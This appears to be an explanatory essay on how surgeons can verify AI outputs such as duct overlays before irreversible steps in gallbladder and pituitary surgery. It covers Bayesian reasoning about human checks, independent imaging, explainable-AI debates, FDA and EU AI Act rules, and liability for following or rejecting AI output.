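1. The explanation reflects the model's reasons.
2. The clinician has a sound standard to compare it with.
3. Wrong outputs tend to produce a disagreement that the clinician can see.
4. The clinician notices the disagreement in time and can still stop.

If all four are true, a pass is a good reason to trust the output more.

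If the explanation is unfaithful, we learn little about the model from a passed check. In the clip applier example, a surgeon who confirms that the triangle is clear can rely on that finding but has no reason to trust the model more on anything the surgeon can't see.

Without a sound standard, the surgeon may pass an output that a better-informed colleague would reject. This is a problem even for the critical view of safety, which surgeons have taught for decades. A study in Sichuan, *Critical view of safety in laparoscopic cholecystectomy: A prospective investigation from both cognitive and executive aspects*, combined a questionnaire with videos of gallbladder removals. Of 105 surgeons, 85 understood the basic idea, but only five stated all three of its conditions correctly. Excluding operations in which the surgeon went straight to a fallback procedure, surgeons achieved the view in 18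 of 99 operations without inflammation and 6 of 61 with it.

If wrong outputs look just like right ones, even a careful surgeon with a perfect standard will pass them. This happens when the common bile duct looks like the cystic duct to both the surgeon and the model.

Finally, a surgeon who notices the error after cutting can only limit the damage. *Injuries during Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy*, a review of legal claims and judgments, says the surgeon must stop before dividing the cystic duct or artery. To stop safely, the surgeon also needs another way to finish the operation, so the last premise depends partly on planning.

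### From a pass to a probability

The effect of a pass is easiest to calculate with odds. An output with an 80% chance of being right has odds of 4 to 1, because it is right four times for every time it is wrong. A pass changes the odds as follows:

odds after a pass = odds before × (share of right outputs that pass ÷ share of wrong outputs that pass)

The alignment checker built by Cho and colleagues provides realistic starting odds. In their test set, the model correctly accepted good alignments in 22.6% of cases and wrongly accepted bad ones in 18.8%. In 10,000 cases, it would accept 2,260 good alignments and 1,880 bad ones, so an accepted alignment has about a 55% chance of being good. The table adds a human check of the accepted alignments, using invented pass rates.

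| | Weak check | Strong check |
|---|---|---|
| Right acceptances that pass | 90% (2,034) | 90% (2,034) |
| Wrong acceptances that pass | 60% (1,128) | 10% (188) |
| A pass multiplies the odds by | 1.5 | 9 |
| Chance the alignment is good after a pass | 64% | 92% |
| Chance the alignment is good after a fail | 23% | 12% |

Both checks pass 90% of correct outputs, but one is very informative and the other barely helps. A manufacturer who reports only that surgeons agreed with 90% of correct outputs therefore leaves out the most important number, which is how often surgeons agreed with incorrect ones. If that were also 90%, a pass would not make an output any more likely to be correct.

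A fail on a weak check should lower confidence in an output more than a pass should raise it. If a check fails 10% of right outputs and 40% of wrong ones, a pass multiplies the odds that the output is right by only 1.5, while a fail divides them by 4. A surgeon can reasonably take a fail seriously while giving little weight to a pass from the same check.

Even if surgeons caught every wrong output, a test would need 29 of them to show with 95% confidence that fewer than 10% get through. The true share that gets through may be much higher for explanations like those in the alignment experiment. Cho and colleagues found that, on the wrong outputs, people who saw explanations did not consistently do better than people who had no AI.

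### How sure to be before an irreversible step

Whether 92% is good enough depends on what happens if the output is wrong. Give the outcome a value of 1 if the surgeon acts on the output and it is right, and a loss of 20 if it is wrong. A safer alternative, such as taking another X-ray or doing a less complete operation, is worth 0.8 either way. Acting is then better only if the probability p that the output is right satisfies

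p × 1 − (1 − p) × 20 > 0.8

which gives p > 20.8/21, or about 99%. If the surgeon could easily undo the mistake, so that the loss was only 1, the threshold would fall to 1.8/2 = 90%. All these values are invented, as are those in the table.

| Loss if the output is wrong | Value of the alternative | Probability needed to act |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 90% |
| 20 | 0.8 | 99% |
| 20 | −5, because the patient is bleeding and delay is dangerous | 71% |

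An alignment that passed the strong check, at 92%, would be good enough for a reversible step but not for drilling beside an artery. A fixed threshold would be a mistake because when waiting does harm, as in the last row, a surgeon may be right to act on an output that would be far too uncertain for a stable patient.

A surgeon who is 95% sure before the check has odds of 19 to 1, and the 99% threshold is 104 to 1. To reach it, a passed check must multiply the odds by about 5.5. A check that passes 90% of right outputs can therefore pass at most about 16% of wrong ones. The weak check would raise the surgeon's confidence only to 97%, and the strong one to 99.4%.

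Whether a surgeon is sure enough to proceed depends on the chance of error in that particular patient. Brunt and colleagues cite large studies in which 0.15% to 0.36% of patients suffered a major bile duct injury, so in an average operation the surgeon would clear the 99% threshold without any AI. But that average includes many easy operations. A loss of 20 may also be far too low. In one study that Brunt and colleagues cite, long-term mortality after a duct injury was more than eight times the expected rate. If the loss were 1,000, the surgeon would need to be 99.98% sure.

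### Why two checks on one image are not independent

When the overlay looks right, the rationale makes sense and the certainty score is high, the effects of these three checks multiply only if the checks are independent. This means that a wrong output that passes one check is no more likely than other wrong outputs to pass the next.

The table starts with 10,000 outputs, of which 95% are right. Each check passes 90% of right outputs and 30% of wrong ones. These pass rates are also invented.

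| | Right outputs remaining | Wrong outputs remaining | Chance of being right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any check | 9,500 | 500 | 95.0% |
| After one check | 8,550 | 150 | 98.3% |
| After a second, independent check | 7,695 | 45 | 99.4% |
| After a second check that passes exactly the same outputs | 8,550 | 150 | 98.3% |

A surgeon who needed to be 99% sure, and who counted the two checks as independent when they weren't, would cut at 98.3%.

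Checks on the same obscured image are likely to resemble the last row. If fat hides a second duct, the overlay won't outline it, the rationale will omit it and the certainty score may stay high, because the model calculates all three from the same pixels. The surgeon looking at the screen can't see the duct either. A second AI model, even one built by another company, adds less than it seems to because it works from the same image.

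The surgeon can make a second look more independent by changing what the camera shows, for example by clearing more fat or turning the gallbladder over to see it from behind. A test that measures something other than how the tissue looks is even better.

### Imaging the bile ducts

An X-ray of the ducts shows injected dye flowing through them, so surface fat doesn't hide them. The main alternative is fluorescence imaging with indocyanine green, a dye that the liver passes into the bile and that glows under near-infrared light. *Optimizing Indocyanine Green Fluorescence Cholangiography in Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy* (Tsavdaris, Geropoulos and colleagues, 2026) reviews 18 randomised trials of fluorescence imaging with 2,832 patients. One of these trials compared it directly with X-rays.

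| | Fluorescence | X-ray |
|---|---|---|
| Cystic duct seen | 90% | 85% |
| Common bile duct seen | 93% | 85% |
| Common hepatic duct seen | 87% | 85% |
| Right and left hepatic ducts seen | 27% | 85% |
| Median time taken | 2.0 minutes | 4.8 minutes |

The low figure for the right and left hepatic ducts matters because surgeons can mistake a stray right hepatic duct for the cystic duct. Fluorescence is also limited as a check on an AI label because every duct that carries bile can glow. The glow helps to tell a duct from an artery, but to tell the cystic duct from the common bile duct, the surgeon also has to see where they join. In another trial in the review, surgeons could see this junction after dissection in 69% of patients with fluorescence and 45% with ordinary light.

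Severe inflammation also weakens the test. Near-infrared light penetrates only 5 to 10 mm of tissue, according to *The difficult laparoscopic cholecystectomy*. In a trial that Brunt and colleagues describe, surgeons detected ducts 40% to 70% less often when inflammation was moderate or severe than when it was minimal. Fluorescence can therefore fail in the same patients as the overlay does. Tsavdaris and colleagues conclude that fluorescence improves the view of some ducts, but that too few injuries occurred in the trials to show whether it prevents injuries.

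X-rays can fail in these patients too. *Application of indocyanine green fluorescence imaging in hepatobiliary surgery* describes them as extremely difficult to perform when widespread adhesions hide the ducts. *The difficult laparoscopic cholecystectomy* reports a study in which the X-ray was incomplete or unclear in 11% of patients and impossible in 15%. Three patients had duct injuries, none of which the X-ray revealed. When the surgeon can't take an X-ray, there is at least no false reassurance from misreading it.

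The evidence that X-rays help surgeons notice an injury is more consistent than the evidence that they prevent one. Brunt and colleagues pooled eight studies with 1,256 injuries and found that the odds of recognising the injury during the operation were almost three times as high when surgeons took an X-ray. Early recognition can keep a surgeon from cutting out a length of duct. A Swedish registry study of 51,041 operations found that patients with acute cholecystitis had lower odds of injury when surgeons used or intended to use the X-ray (odds ratio 0.44). It found no difference among patients who had never had acute cholecystitis (odds ratio 1.06).

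Two later meta-analyses described in *The difficult laparoscopic cholecystectomy* had different results on whether surgeons should X-ray everyone. One covered more than two million patients and found injuries in 0.36% with routine X-rays and 0.53% with selective ones. The other, of 440,659 patients, found no significant difference. Hospitals that X-ray everyone may differ from others in many ways. A trial to settle the matter would need at least 4,500 patients in each group, which Brunt and colleagues consider impractical.

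The X-ray also carries a small risk, because the surgeon has to open the tube to inject the dye. If the surgeon opens the common bile duct by mistake, the hole needs repair but is much less serious than a complete cut.

Laparoscopic ultrasound avoids opening the duct. Brunt and colleagues cite two reviews in which it showed the anatomy about as often as X-rays did, and a study that found no injuries in 248 operations with ultrasound and 11 in 594 without it. *Injuries during Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy* describes it as less accurate than X-rays and hard to learn. Both can be true if the good results come mainly from surgeons who have had plenty of practice with it.

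### Doppler and image guidance near the carotid artery

A Doppler probe is the main independent check on an AI outline of the carotid artery around the pituitary. The probe sends out ultrasound, and moving blood changes the frequency of the echo. *The Use of Intraoperative Microvascular Doppler in Vascular Neurosurgery* explains that the change is proportional to the speed of the flow. Because the probe detects movement, it can find an artery that doesn't show up on camera. *Endoscopic Transorbital Approach to Skull Base Lesions* describes surgeons using it to locate a stretch of the carotid artery hidden behind a nerve.

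A signal from the probe is strong evidence of an artery, but silence is weaker evidence that the bone is safe to drill. The probe can miss an artery if the surgeon holds it at right angles to the flow, because the frequency then hardly changes, and it tests only the spot it points at. To estimate the odds that drilling is safe when the probe is silent, a surgeon would need to know how often it stays silent over a carotid artery.

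Image guidance relies on the earlier scan, so glare and blood on the lens don't affect it. It is especially useful when the surgeon has lost the midline, which *Internal Carotid Artery Injury in Transsphenoidal Surgery* names among the main causes of carotid injury. The bony partition inside the sphenoid sinus seems to mark the midline but often lies to one side, so it could mislead both a surgeon and a video model, while the scan shows the true position.

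Image guidance relies on a scan, which can't show what has changed since it was taken. In *Use of Ultrasound for Navigating the Internal Carotid Artery*, Giurintano, Gurrola and colleagues (2021) point out that structures can shift as the surgeon removes a tumour, and that Doppler shows their current position. Image guidance and Doppler can therefore catch different errors. Image guidance also isn't an independent check on an AI output that comes from the navigation system, because one bad alignment would make both wrong.

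European skull base surgeons already use Doppler probes and navigation selectively. In *Endoscopic endonasal pituitary surgery*, a consensus statement, 90.9% of respondents used a Doppler probe, usually when the tumour surrounded the artery or the gap between the arteries was narrow. Most (72.7%) reserved navigation for selected cases, such as recurrent tumours. These percentages match 10 and 8 out of 11, so there may have been as few as 11 respondents.

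### A second surgeon

Unlike a probe, a colleague can notice that the first surgeon has misread the anatomy. *Injuries during Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy* recommends a more expert surgeon who has not been involved from the start, because that person has not formed the same false mental picture.

There is little evidence that a second surgeon's check prevents bile duct injuries. *The difficult laparoscopic cholecystectomy* states that a second surgeon can prevent misidentification injuries in up to 18% of cases, but it takes the figure from another publication. Brunt and colleagues found only one study comparing two surgeons with one and excluded it because it had no data on duct injuries. They made no recommendation on the question, though they suggest a low threshold for calling for help. In an American study they cite, surgeons with about 21 years in practice injured the duct in 0.14%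 of operations, compared with 0.47% for those with about six years.

A second opinion is less independent if the colleague sees the label "cystic duct" on the screen or hears the first surgeon's answer before answering. The surgeon should switch off the overlay, move the gallbladder so the colleague can see both sides, and ask "What are these two tubes?"

### One gallbladder operation: before surgery

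The following procedure applies these points to a 58-year-old man admitted as an emergency with mild acute cholecystitis, a thick-walled gallbladder and one mild long-term illness. The hospital has a system that outlines structures and reports whether the surgeon has achieved the critical view. Most of the steps come from published advice, but nobody seems to have tested the whole sequence.

*The difficult laparoscopic cholecystectomy* reproduces a score by Nassar and colleagues for estimating the risk of a difficult operation. This patient gets 4 points for cholecystitis, 2 for his thick gallbladder wall, 2 for the emergency admission, and 1 each for his age, sex and general health. His total of 11 puts him in the high-risk group (7 or more), in which 80% of operations were difficult, compared with 11% in the low-risk group. The surgeon should therefore start with less confidence than in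 a routine case.

The team should find out what share of the AI system's wrong outputs surgeons caught, preferably in operations on inflamed gallbladders. If nobody has measured this, the team should treat the system's output as a possible reason for doubt, but not use it to resolve doubt.

The team reads the guidelines before the operation because there is no time to compare versions during it. Brunt and colleagues suggest using X-rays liberally in acute cholecystitis, and the newer SAGES guideline suggests using them routinely, so the team plans an X-ray and makes sure the equipment and staff are available.

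**The team should agree when to override the system.** In *Artificial intelligence for perioperative precision in surgical oncology*, Pan (2026) proposes that clinicians override an output when the input is poor, key data are missing, confidence is below a tested threshold, or the output conflicts with anatomy, guidelines or the patient's goals. If the system fails, the team should return to standard care. Pan wrote these rules for cancer care, but they suit this operation equally well.

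Before operating, the surgeon chooses a fallback in case the planned operation has to stop, discusses it with the patient and finds out which colleague could come to help. *Post-cholecystectomy Bile Duct Injury in Mexico* recommends making such plans in advance and treating a change of operation as a safety measure, not a technical failure. Surgeons who see it as a failure may be tempted to carry on with the original operation.

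### One gallbladder operation: before the cut

During the operation, the surgeon can do most of the remaining steps in seconds. The X-ray takes about five minutes.

1. **Find the landmarks.** The surgeon pulls the camera back and locates the bile duct, the hepatic artery, the bowel and the fixed grooves on the liver. One of these, Rouvière's sulcus, is visible in about 80% of people. *The difficult laparoscopic cholecystectomy* advises dissecting only above a line from this groove across the base of the neighbouring liver segment.
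2. **Give an unaided reading.** With the overlay off, the surgeon names both tubes aloud and says where each one ends.
3. **Switch on the AI output.** If it agrees, the surgeon continues without skipping any step. If it disagrees, nobody places a clip until the surgeon has followed the tube in question and found out why. If smoke or blood obscures the view, the surgeon cleans the lens before considering the output at all.
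4. **Check each anatomical condition.** The surgeon switches the overlay off again and checks the three conditions of the critical view one by one, from the front and from behind, even if the system reports "achieved".
5. **Apply the guideline.** The team has already read it, so the surgeon only has to decide whether the anatomy is clear. If it isn't, imaging is no longer just part of the plan but a strong recommendation.
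6. **Make the independent check.** The X-ray should show dye in the bowel, the common hepatic duct and both ducts from the liver. If the ducts towards the liver don't fill, the surgeon may have opened the common bile duct by mistake. A second person should read the image before hearing the surgeon's interpretation.
7. **Apply the stopping rule.** The surgeon cuts only if all three conditions are met, the X-ray agrees and no disagreement remains unexplained. A tube too wide for the clip is also a reason to stop, because *Navigating the Impossible Gallbladder* warns that it may be the common bile duct. So is a second duct, until imaging has identified it.

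If the X-ray is impossible or unclear, the surgeon can try ultrasound or call the colleague. If the ducts are still uncertain, the surgeon leaves them uncut and switches to the fallback operation, even if the screen shows "achieved" with 99% certainty.

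## Whether a reviewable explanation should be required

It isn't obvious that regulators, hospitals or courts should require an AI to explain its output. A surgeon who has taken an X-ray of the ducts and looked at the gallbladder from both sides can decide whether to cut without knowing why the AI reported "achieved". Some researchers want explanations because they think clinicians would otherwise lose control of the technology. Others would rather have proof that the system works, and still others would replace opaque models with ones that people can read directly.

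### Explanations as a way to keep control

Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, answer seven common criticisms of AI explanations. They also argue that a model can work worse for some groups of patients, lose reliability when the input data changes, or depend on accidental patterns in its training data. Hospitals can also adopt it very quickly. A trial covers only some patients and conditions, so some failures will appear later, in ordinary use. Clinicians are well placed to notice these failures, but only if they can see why the system gave its output.

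Suppose a model predicts a low risk of complications, and its explanation shows that it treated an abnormal blood result as harmless. A doctor who finds that result worrying has a specific reason to distrust the prediction and can report the problem so that others look for it. Cinà and colleagues add that developers can use explanations to discard a clinically implausible model before testing it on anyone.

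*Can surgeons trust AI?*, by Brandenburg, Müller-Stich and colleagues (2025), makes a similar case for surgery. Surgeons often have little time to reconsider an action or question a recommendation, so they need to rely on a system with confidence. In their view, the predictions don't have to be perfectly accurate, but the surgeon has to understand why the system made them and how uncertain they are. *Unveiling the Algorithm*, a review of explainable AI in surgery, also treats explanations as more important when time is short.

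One objection to requiring an explanation is that a surgeon with no time to question a recommendation has no time to question its explanation either. The explanation would then mostly affect the surgeon's confidence, and in several experiments clinicians became more confident without catching more errors. Brandenburg and colleagues survey methods of explanation but don't test whether surgeons can use them under pressure. Their argument is stronger for the planned pause before cutting than for the dissection that leads up to it.

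Cinà and colleagues accept that people misread explanations, but argue that the remedy is training. Researchers also misuse p-values, they say, the usual measure of whether a result could be due to chance, and nobody concludes that science should abandon significance tests. This is a good answer to anyone who wants to ban explanations, but a hospital required to use them would need evidence that the training works, and there is little so far.

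They also concede that a heat map doesn't show what the model recognised in the highlighted area, which matters greatly for surgery. A glucose level in a patient's record, by contrast, has a clear meaning by itself, so a doctor can judge whether it is a sensible reason. The argument from control is therefore strongest for recommendations based on records, made days before an operation, and weakest for those based on surgical video, made just before a cut.

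Cinà and colleagues do not ask for a strict legal requirement either. They think explanation techniques may not be mature enough, and suggest that regulators allow explanations without prescribing a method and ask developers to justify the one they chose. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* presents a more optimistic view of explanations that only approximate a model's reasoning. It argues that they can still improve clinicians' working understanding, increase the combined accuracy of clinicians and AI, and help clinicians justify their decisions.

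### Proven performance as the standard

In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) caution against requiring models in clinical use to be explainable. Current explanation techniques can fail in ways that cause problems for decisions about individual patients, so Ghassemi and colleagues recommend rigorous testing, on the developers' own data and on data from elsewhere, as a more direct way to achieve what people want from explanations.

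*Beware explanations from AI in health care* notes that a substantial share of the AI devices that the FDA has allowed on the market use models that nobody can interpret directly. Requiring explanations of these models would in practice mean adding a second, approximate model afterwards, and critics distrust this kind of explanation.

Opponents of requiring an explanation often compare AI with drugs. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and nobody is yet sure why lithium stabilises mood. Doctors have also sometimes harmed patients by acting on convincing explanations. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy for breast cancer, on the theory that removing as much tissue as possible would make the cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed that the theory was false, but by then many women had irreversibly lost tissue.

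Cinà and colleagues think the comparison with drugs is misguided. They see AI as closer to a radiography machine, which only specialists may operate because the user has to understand it well enough to control the ways it can fail. They also note that patients in trials often differ from those in ordinary practice, that trial results go out of date, and that statistically reliable evidence is slow and expensive to collect.

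Validation has real weaknesses, but explaining an output doesn't fix them. A heat map, for example, can't show a hospital whether a trial's patients resembled its own. A supporter of validation can argue that researchers should instead improve it by comparing clinicians who use the system with standard care, repeating the test after each major update, and limiting the system to the tasks they tested.

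A more serious difficulty is that the worst injuries are rare. Suppose surgeons cut the wrong duct in 0.3% of operations and an AI overlay halved that rate. A trial would need about 15,600 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is more than three times the minimum size of the X-ray trial that Brunt and colleagues considered impractical. Researchers will usually have to measure something else, such as how often surgeons achieve the critical view or reject a wrong label, and assume that fewer injuries will follow.

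The two sides agree more than the titles of their papers suggest. Cinà and colleagues regard thorough testing as essential whether or not a model provides explanations, and neither side wants the law to require explanations now. The sides disagree mainly about whether explanations are worth pursuing and showing to clinicians. Blackman, who reviewed the published arguments on both sides, finds a compelling case against opaque systems that act autonomously, but not against all medical AI that lacks an explanation.

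### Models that people can read directly

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, rejects the choice between an explained black box and an unexplained one. Her first premise is that a separate explanation of a model must sometimes be wrong, because one that matched the model in every case could replace it. If the explanation matches in 90% of cases, it is wrong in the other 10%, and the user doesn't know which ones.

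Her second premise is that a readable model is often just as accurate. This applies mainly to structured data, meaning tables of meaningful facts such as age or blood pressure. In her best-known example, Rudin compares a very short list of rules with COMPAS, a commercial score used in American courts to predict whether someone will be arrested again. COMPAS needs more than 130 pieces of information, but she reports that the rules do about equally well on data from Broward County in Florida. The rules predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three, and they predict no arrest for everyone else.

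A judge can see at once that these rules ignore how serious the current charge is, and can allow for that. COMPAS ignores it too, but Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. Long forms are also more likely to contain mistakes. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one error.

Surgery already has models of this kind. The points score by Nassar and colleagues, which put the 58-year-old man with cholecystitis in the high-risk group, shows the surgeon every fact it counts and how much each adds. Cinà and colleagues cite a readable model for predicting strokes that matched the most accurate machine learning methods.

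Many researchers object that complex models are usually more accurate. Rudin replies by citing her own work on failures in New York City's electricity grid. On a fixed set of data, the algorithms differed by at most 1%. The team gained far more by interpreting the results, which exposed errors in the data and false assumptions about how the data were generated.

Rudin's case is weaker for images. She accepts that deep learning has greatly improved computer vision and that interpretability is much harder to define there, but argues that developers can build in some forms of it without losing accuracy. ReasonCVS's results give her some support, since each structured part made its verdicts more accurate. But neural networks still outline the ducts and answer the questions in that system, and nobody can read how they do it the way a judge can read three rules.

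A readable rule can also mislead. In one well-known case, a model learned that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than other patients. The pattern was real, because hospitals sent these patients straight to intensive care. A doctor who reads the rule might notice the problem, but one who takes it to mean that asthma is protective might withhold the care that kept these patients alive.

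Rudin considers two possible laws. The stricter one would forbid using a black box for certain high-stakes decisions whenever a readable model performs equally well. She warns that companies might stop developing useful systems if legislators applied this law too broadly. The milder one would only require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate readable methods are on the same task.

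For surgical video, the stricter law would probably change little, because a maker could show that its network is more accurate than any fully readable alternative. The milder law could be more useful. Suppose the maker of a critical view system had to report that its own model was right 85% of the time and that a model limited to three yes-or-no conditions was right 83% of the time (both figures are invented). A hospital could then decide whether two percentage points of accuracy are worth giving up a result that surgeons can check condition by condition.

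### What irreversibility changes

The comparison with aspirin is weakest just before an irreversible step. A doctor who sees a blood pressure drug working too strongly can lower the dose, but a surgeon who cuts the wrong duct gets no warning while the mistake can still be corrected. That is a strong reason to check the output for each patient beforehand. But it doesn't follow that the check has to use an explanation, because an X-ray can show that a label is wrong without showing why the model chose it.

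It also makes the gap between an average and an individual more important. Berz (2026), in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, points out that a system which outperforms the average doctor may not outperform the doctor treating the patient. She compares this with *XYZ v Schering*, an English case about oral contraceptives, in which the court considered whether a doubled risk of disease could show that the pill had caused a particular woman's illness. If 100 women would have fallen ill anyway and 200 do so on the pill, the pill caused half of the 200 cases, but no one can tell from these figures which half a particular woman belongs to.

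If a system labelled ducts correctly in 97% of trial operations, the surgeon would still have to judge whether this patient is one of the other 3%. An explanation helps if it contains facts relevant to that judgement. Berz suggests that a display could show which of the patient's features led to an estimate, how uncertain the estimate is, and whether the patient differs from those in the training data. A warning that the training data included no gallbladders scarred by earlier surgery would be more useful to the surgeon than a highlight over the duct. However, models are often poor at recognising unfamiliar scenes, so the absence of a warning would be only weak evidence that the patient resembles those in the training data.

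A law that only required systems to display an explanation would be hard to justify on this evidence, because a manufacturer could comply with a plausible heat map that has little to do with the model's output. It would make more sense to require that clinicians can check the specific claims in an output before they act, and that the manufacturer has measured how often clinicians catch wrong claims. For example, a surgeon needs a way to check whether an overlay has labeled a tube correctly more than an explanation of how the model chose the label.

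### The American test of independent review

American law contains a rule of this type, but mainly for software far from the operating table. Under section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which Congress added in 2016, some software for clinicians is not a medical device and needs no FDA review. It has to meet four conditions:

1. It doesn't acquire, process or analyse a medical image or a signal from a diagnostic device.
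2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that the professional isn't meant to rely primarily on the software.

The FDA interpreted these conditions in its September 2022 guidance. For the last condition, it looked for a plain description of the software's inputs, its logic, the data behind it and its validation results. It also considered software for time-critical decisions ineligible, because the professional probably won't have time for the review.

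| Output | Can it avoid FDA review as a device? |
|---|---|
| Overlay that colours the cystic duct | No, because it analyses an image |
| Verdict that the critical view is "achieved" | No, for the same reason |
| Advice from the patient's record to operate this week, with the guideline passage | Possibly, if the surgeon can review the basis |
| Advice during severe bleeding | Unlikely, because the decision is time-critical |

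The 2022 guidance was also strict about software that gives one specific answer instead of a list of options. The FDA relaxed this in January 2026. It no longer intends to enforce the device rules against software that recommends a single option when only that option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. The exclusion of image analysis is in the statute, so guidance can't remove it.

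Software that fails the test is still allowed, but it has to follow the FDA's rules for devices. *Risk and Liability in the Deployment of AI Systems for Surgery*, by Hashimoto, Marwaha and colleagues, summarises these rules for surgeons. The agency's framework grades software by how much its information matters to the decision and how serious the patient's condition is. Software with a higher grade faces stricter review and monitoring. A manufacturer can also submit a plan for future changes and then make them without a new application.

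Somewhat oddly, a company has a strong incentive to make the basis of its advice reviewable when its software reads records and the clinician has plenty of time, but the statute doesn't require a company whose overlay appears seconds before a cut to explain each output. The second company still has to satisfy the FDA that its device is safe and effective. The test also depends on what the software is intended to do, so the manufacturer doesn't have to show that clinicians actually review the basis of the advice, or that they find errors when they do.

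Hashimoto and colleagues also cite a concern from the Brookings Institution, a think tank, that many AI tools fall outside the FDA's authority. They warn surgeons that no regulator has evaluated or authorised general-purpose chatbots for clinical decisions.

### The European Union's AI Act

The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024. According to Berz, an AI medical device counts as high-risk under the Act if the EU's device rules require an outside body to assess it. Most diagnostic AI tools need such an assessment, and a surgical overlay probably would too.

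The Act places several duties on the manufacturer. Article 11 requires technical documentation, including the system's general logic and main design choices. Article 13 requires the system to be transparent enough for its deployer, usually the hospital, to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Article 14 requires that the people overseeing the system be able to understand its limits, stay alert to over-reliance, disregard or override an output, and stop the system. Berz notes that Article 26 also requires deployers to monitor the system and keep its automatic logs for at least six months.

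None of these articles requires a heat map or a written rationale. A manufacturer might comply by providing clear instructions, a list of known failures and a pedal that switches the overlay off. Berz reports a concern that the transparency rules often leave out clinicians and patients. That could easily happen if the information goes to the hospital's purchasing department and never reaches the surgeon.

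Article 86 of the Act gives people a right to an explanation, but few surgical patients could use it. It covers decisions based on systems from a list of high-risk uses, such as credit scoring, whereas most medical devices are classed as high-risk under the device rules instead. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people rights against decisions based solely on automated processing, but these rarely apply when a surgeon makes the decision. Rudin adds that even where European law calls for an explanation, it isn't clear that the explanation has to be accurate, complete or faithful to the model.

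The high-risk duties don't apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amending law moved their start dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date is for AI in products, such as medical devices, that other EU safety laws already cover. Until then, manufacturers of surgical AI mainly have to follow the existing device rules.

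### Liability for following a wrong output

A regulator decides whether a hospital may use a system. If a patient is injured, a court may have to decide whether the clinician was negligent, meaning that the clinician caused the harm by failing to take reasonable care. In England, a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion would accept what the doctor did (the *Bolam* test of 1957), as long as that opinion has a logical basis (*Bolitho*, 1997).

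Berz applies these tests to AI. A clinician will normally appear reasonable at first sight if they rely on a system endorsed by a body such as NICE, which issues clinical guidance in England. That protection weakens if the clinician uses the system outside its intended purpose, ignores a warning in the manual, or overlooks evidence that contradicts the output. When the stakes are grave and the system gives no discernible reason for its output, Berz thinks the clinician may have a duty to investigate further.

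Hashimoto and colleagues describe a similar position in surgery. Courts have been reluctant to excuse doctors who blame a tool, and have found them liable for relying on faulty guidelines or diagnostic software, because a doctor has to verify critical information independently. Suppose an overlay labels the common bile duct "cystic duct" and the surgeon cuts it without completing the critical view. The label would be a poor defence, since a careful surgeon would have met the three conditions of the critical view with or without AI. If the surgeon had met all three and the X-ray had seemed to confirm the label, the patient would find negligence much harder to prove.

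The developer and the hospital may share the liability. According to Hashimoto and colleagues, a patient could sue the developer for a defective design, poor testing or a failure to warn about known limits. The hospital could be liable if it bought an unsuitable system or failed to maintain it. Its contract with the developer may also require it to bear some of the cost of claims.

### Liability for rejecting a right output

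Suppose instead that the system warns that the tube is the common bile duct, and the surgeon overrides the warning and cuts it. The patient's lawyer will argue that the surgeon should have heeded the warning. Berz argues that a system's superior record is not enough to create a duty to follow it. In her view, such a duty can arise only if the system is lawful to use, a recognised body has endorsed it, it suits the patient, and the clinician can understand in clinical terms why it gave the output. Even then, a clinician may depart from the output for a good reason, such as a known weakness of the system in patients like this one, but not because of vague unease.

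On this view, an explanation increases the clinician's obligations. A surgeon can more easily justify ignoring an unexplained alarm than one that adds "this tube passes behind the duodenum", because the surgeon can check that claim in a few seconds. Passing behind the duodenum is a recognised sign of the common bile duct, so a surgeon who cut without checking would need a reason, whatever the law on AI.

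Rejecting an AI's recommendation may not protect clinicians from blame as much as they expect. Hashimoto and colleagues cite a survey in which members of the public judged cases where an AI recommended departing from standard care. When the patient did badly, clinicians who rejected the recommendation were no safer from blame than those who followed it. Survey answers may not match verdicts, but they give some idea of how jurors might react in countries where juries decide such cases.

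### Whether an explanation protects the clinician

An explanation can help either side in court. The table applies Berz's reasoning to a surgeon who cut the wrong duct after the system reported "achieved".

| What the surgeon had | Likely effect |
|---|---|
| A heat map that highlighted the clip applier | Exposes the surgeon, who had a visible reason to doubt the verdict |
| A rationale that matched the anatomy on the screen | Helps to show that relying on it was reasonable, but doesn't excuse a missed check |
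| No explanation, but an X-ray that seemed to agree | Protects the surgeon, because an independent test supported the decision |
| No explanation and no other check | Exposes the surgeon, who may have had a duty to investigate |

In the last two rows, the surgeon's position depends on the X-ray, not the explanation. In *Neurosurgery, explainable AI, and legal liability*, Matulionyte, Suero Molina and Di Ieva (2024) similarly find that current explanation techniques have limited significance in determining liability, and they call for more openness about how developers trained and validated a system. A court could use this information to decide whether the hospital should have bought the system and whether the surgeon should have known it was unreliable in patients like the one injured.

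Berz puts more trust in explanations. She describes heat maps as an intuitive way to trace a model's reasoning, and she bases the duty to follow an output partly on such tools. The evidence on whether explanations are faithful to the model's actual reasoning weakens that part of her argument. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, for example, describes explanations added to finished models as unstable and only loosely tied to the model's logic. A court that took a heat map at face value might blame a surgeon for ignoring a "reason" that had played no part in the output. Even if the map was unfaithful, it is still relevant evidence of what a surgeon who saw it had reason to doubt.

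Records may matter more than explanations. In *Keefe*, an English case that Berz discusses, an employer had failed to take the noise measurements that the law required, so the court looked more favourably on the worker's evidence. In *Shawe-Lincoln*, by contrast, nobody had a duty to keep the missing call log, and its absence didn't count against the defendant. If a hospital loses AI logs that it is legally obliged to keep, a court could likewise look more favourably on the claimant's evidence.

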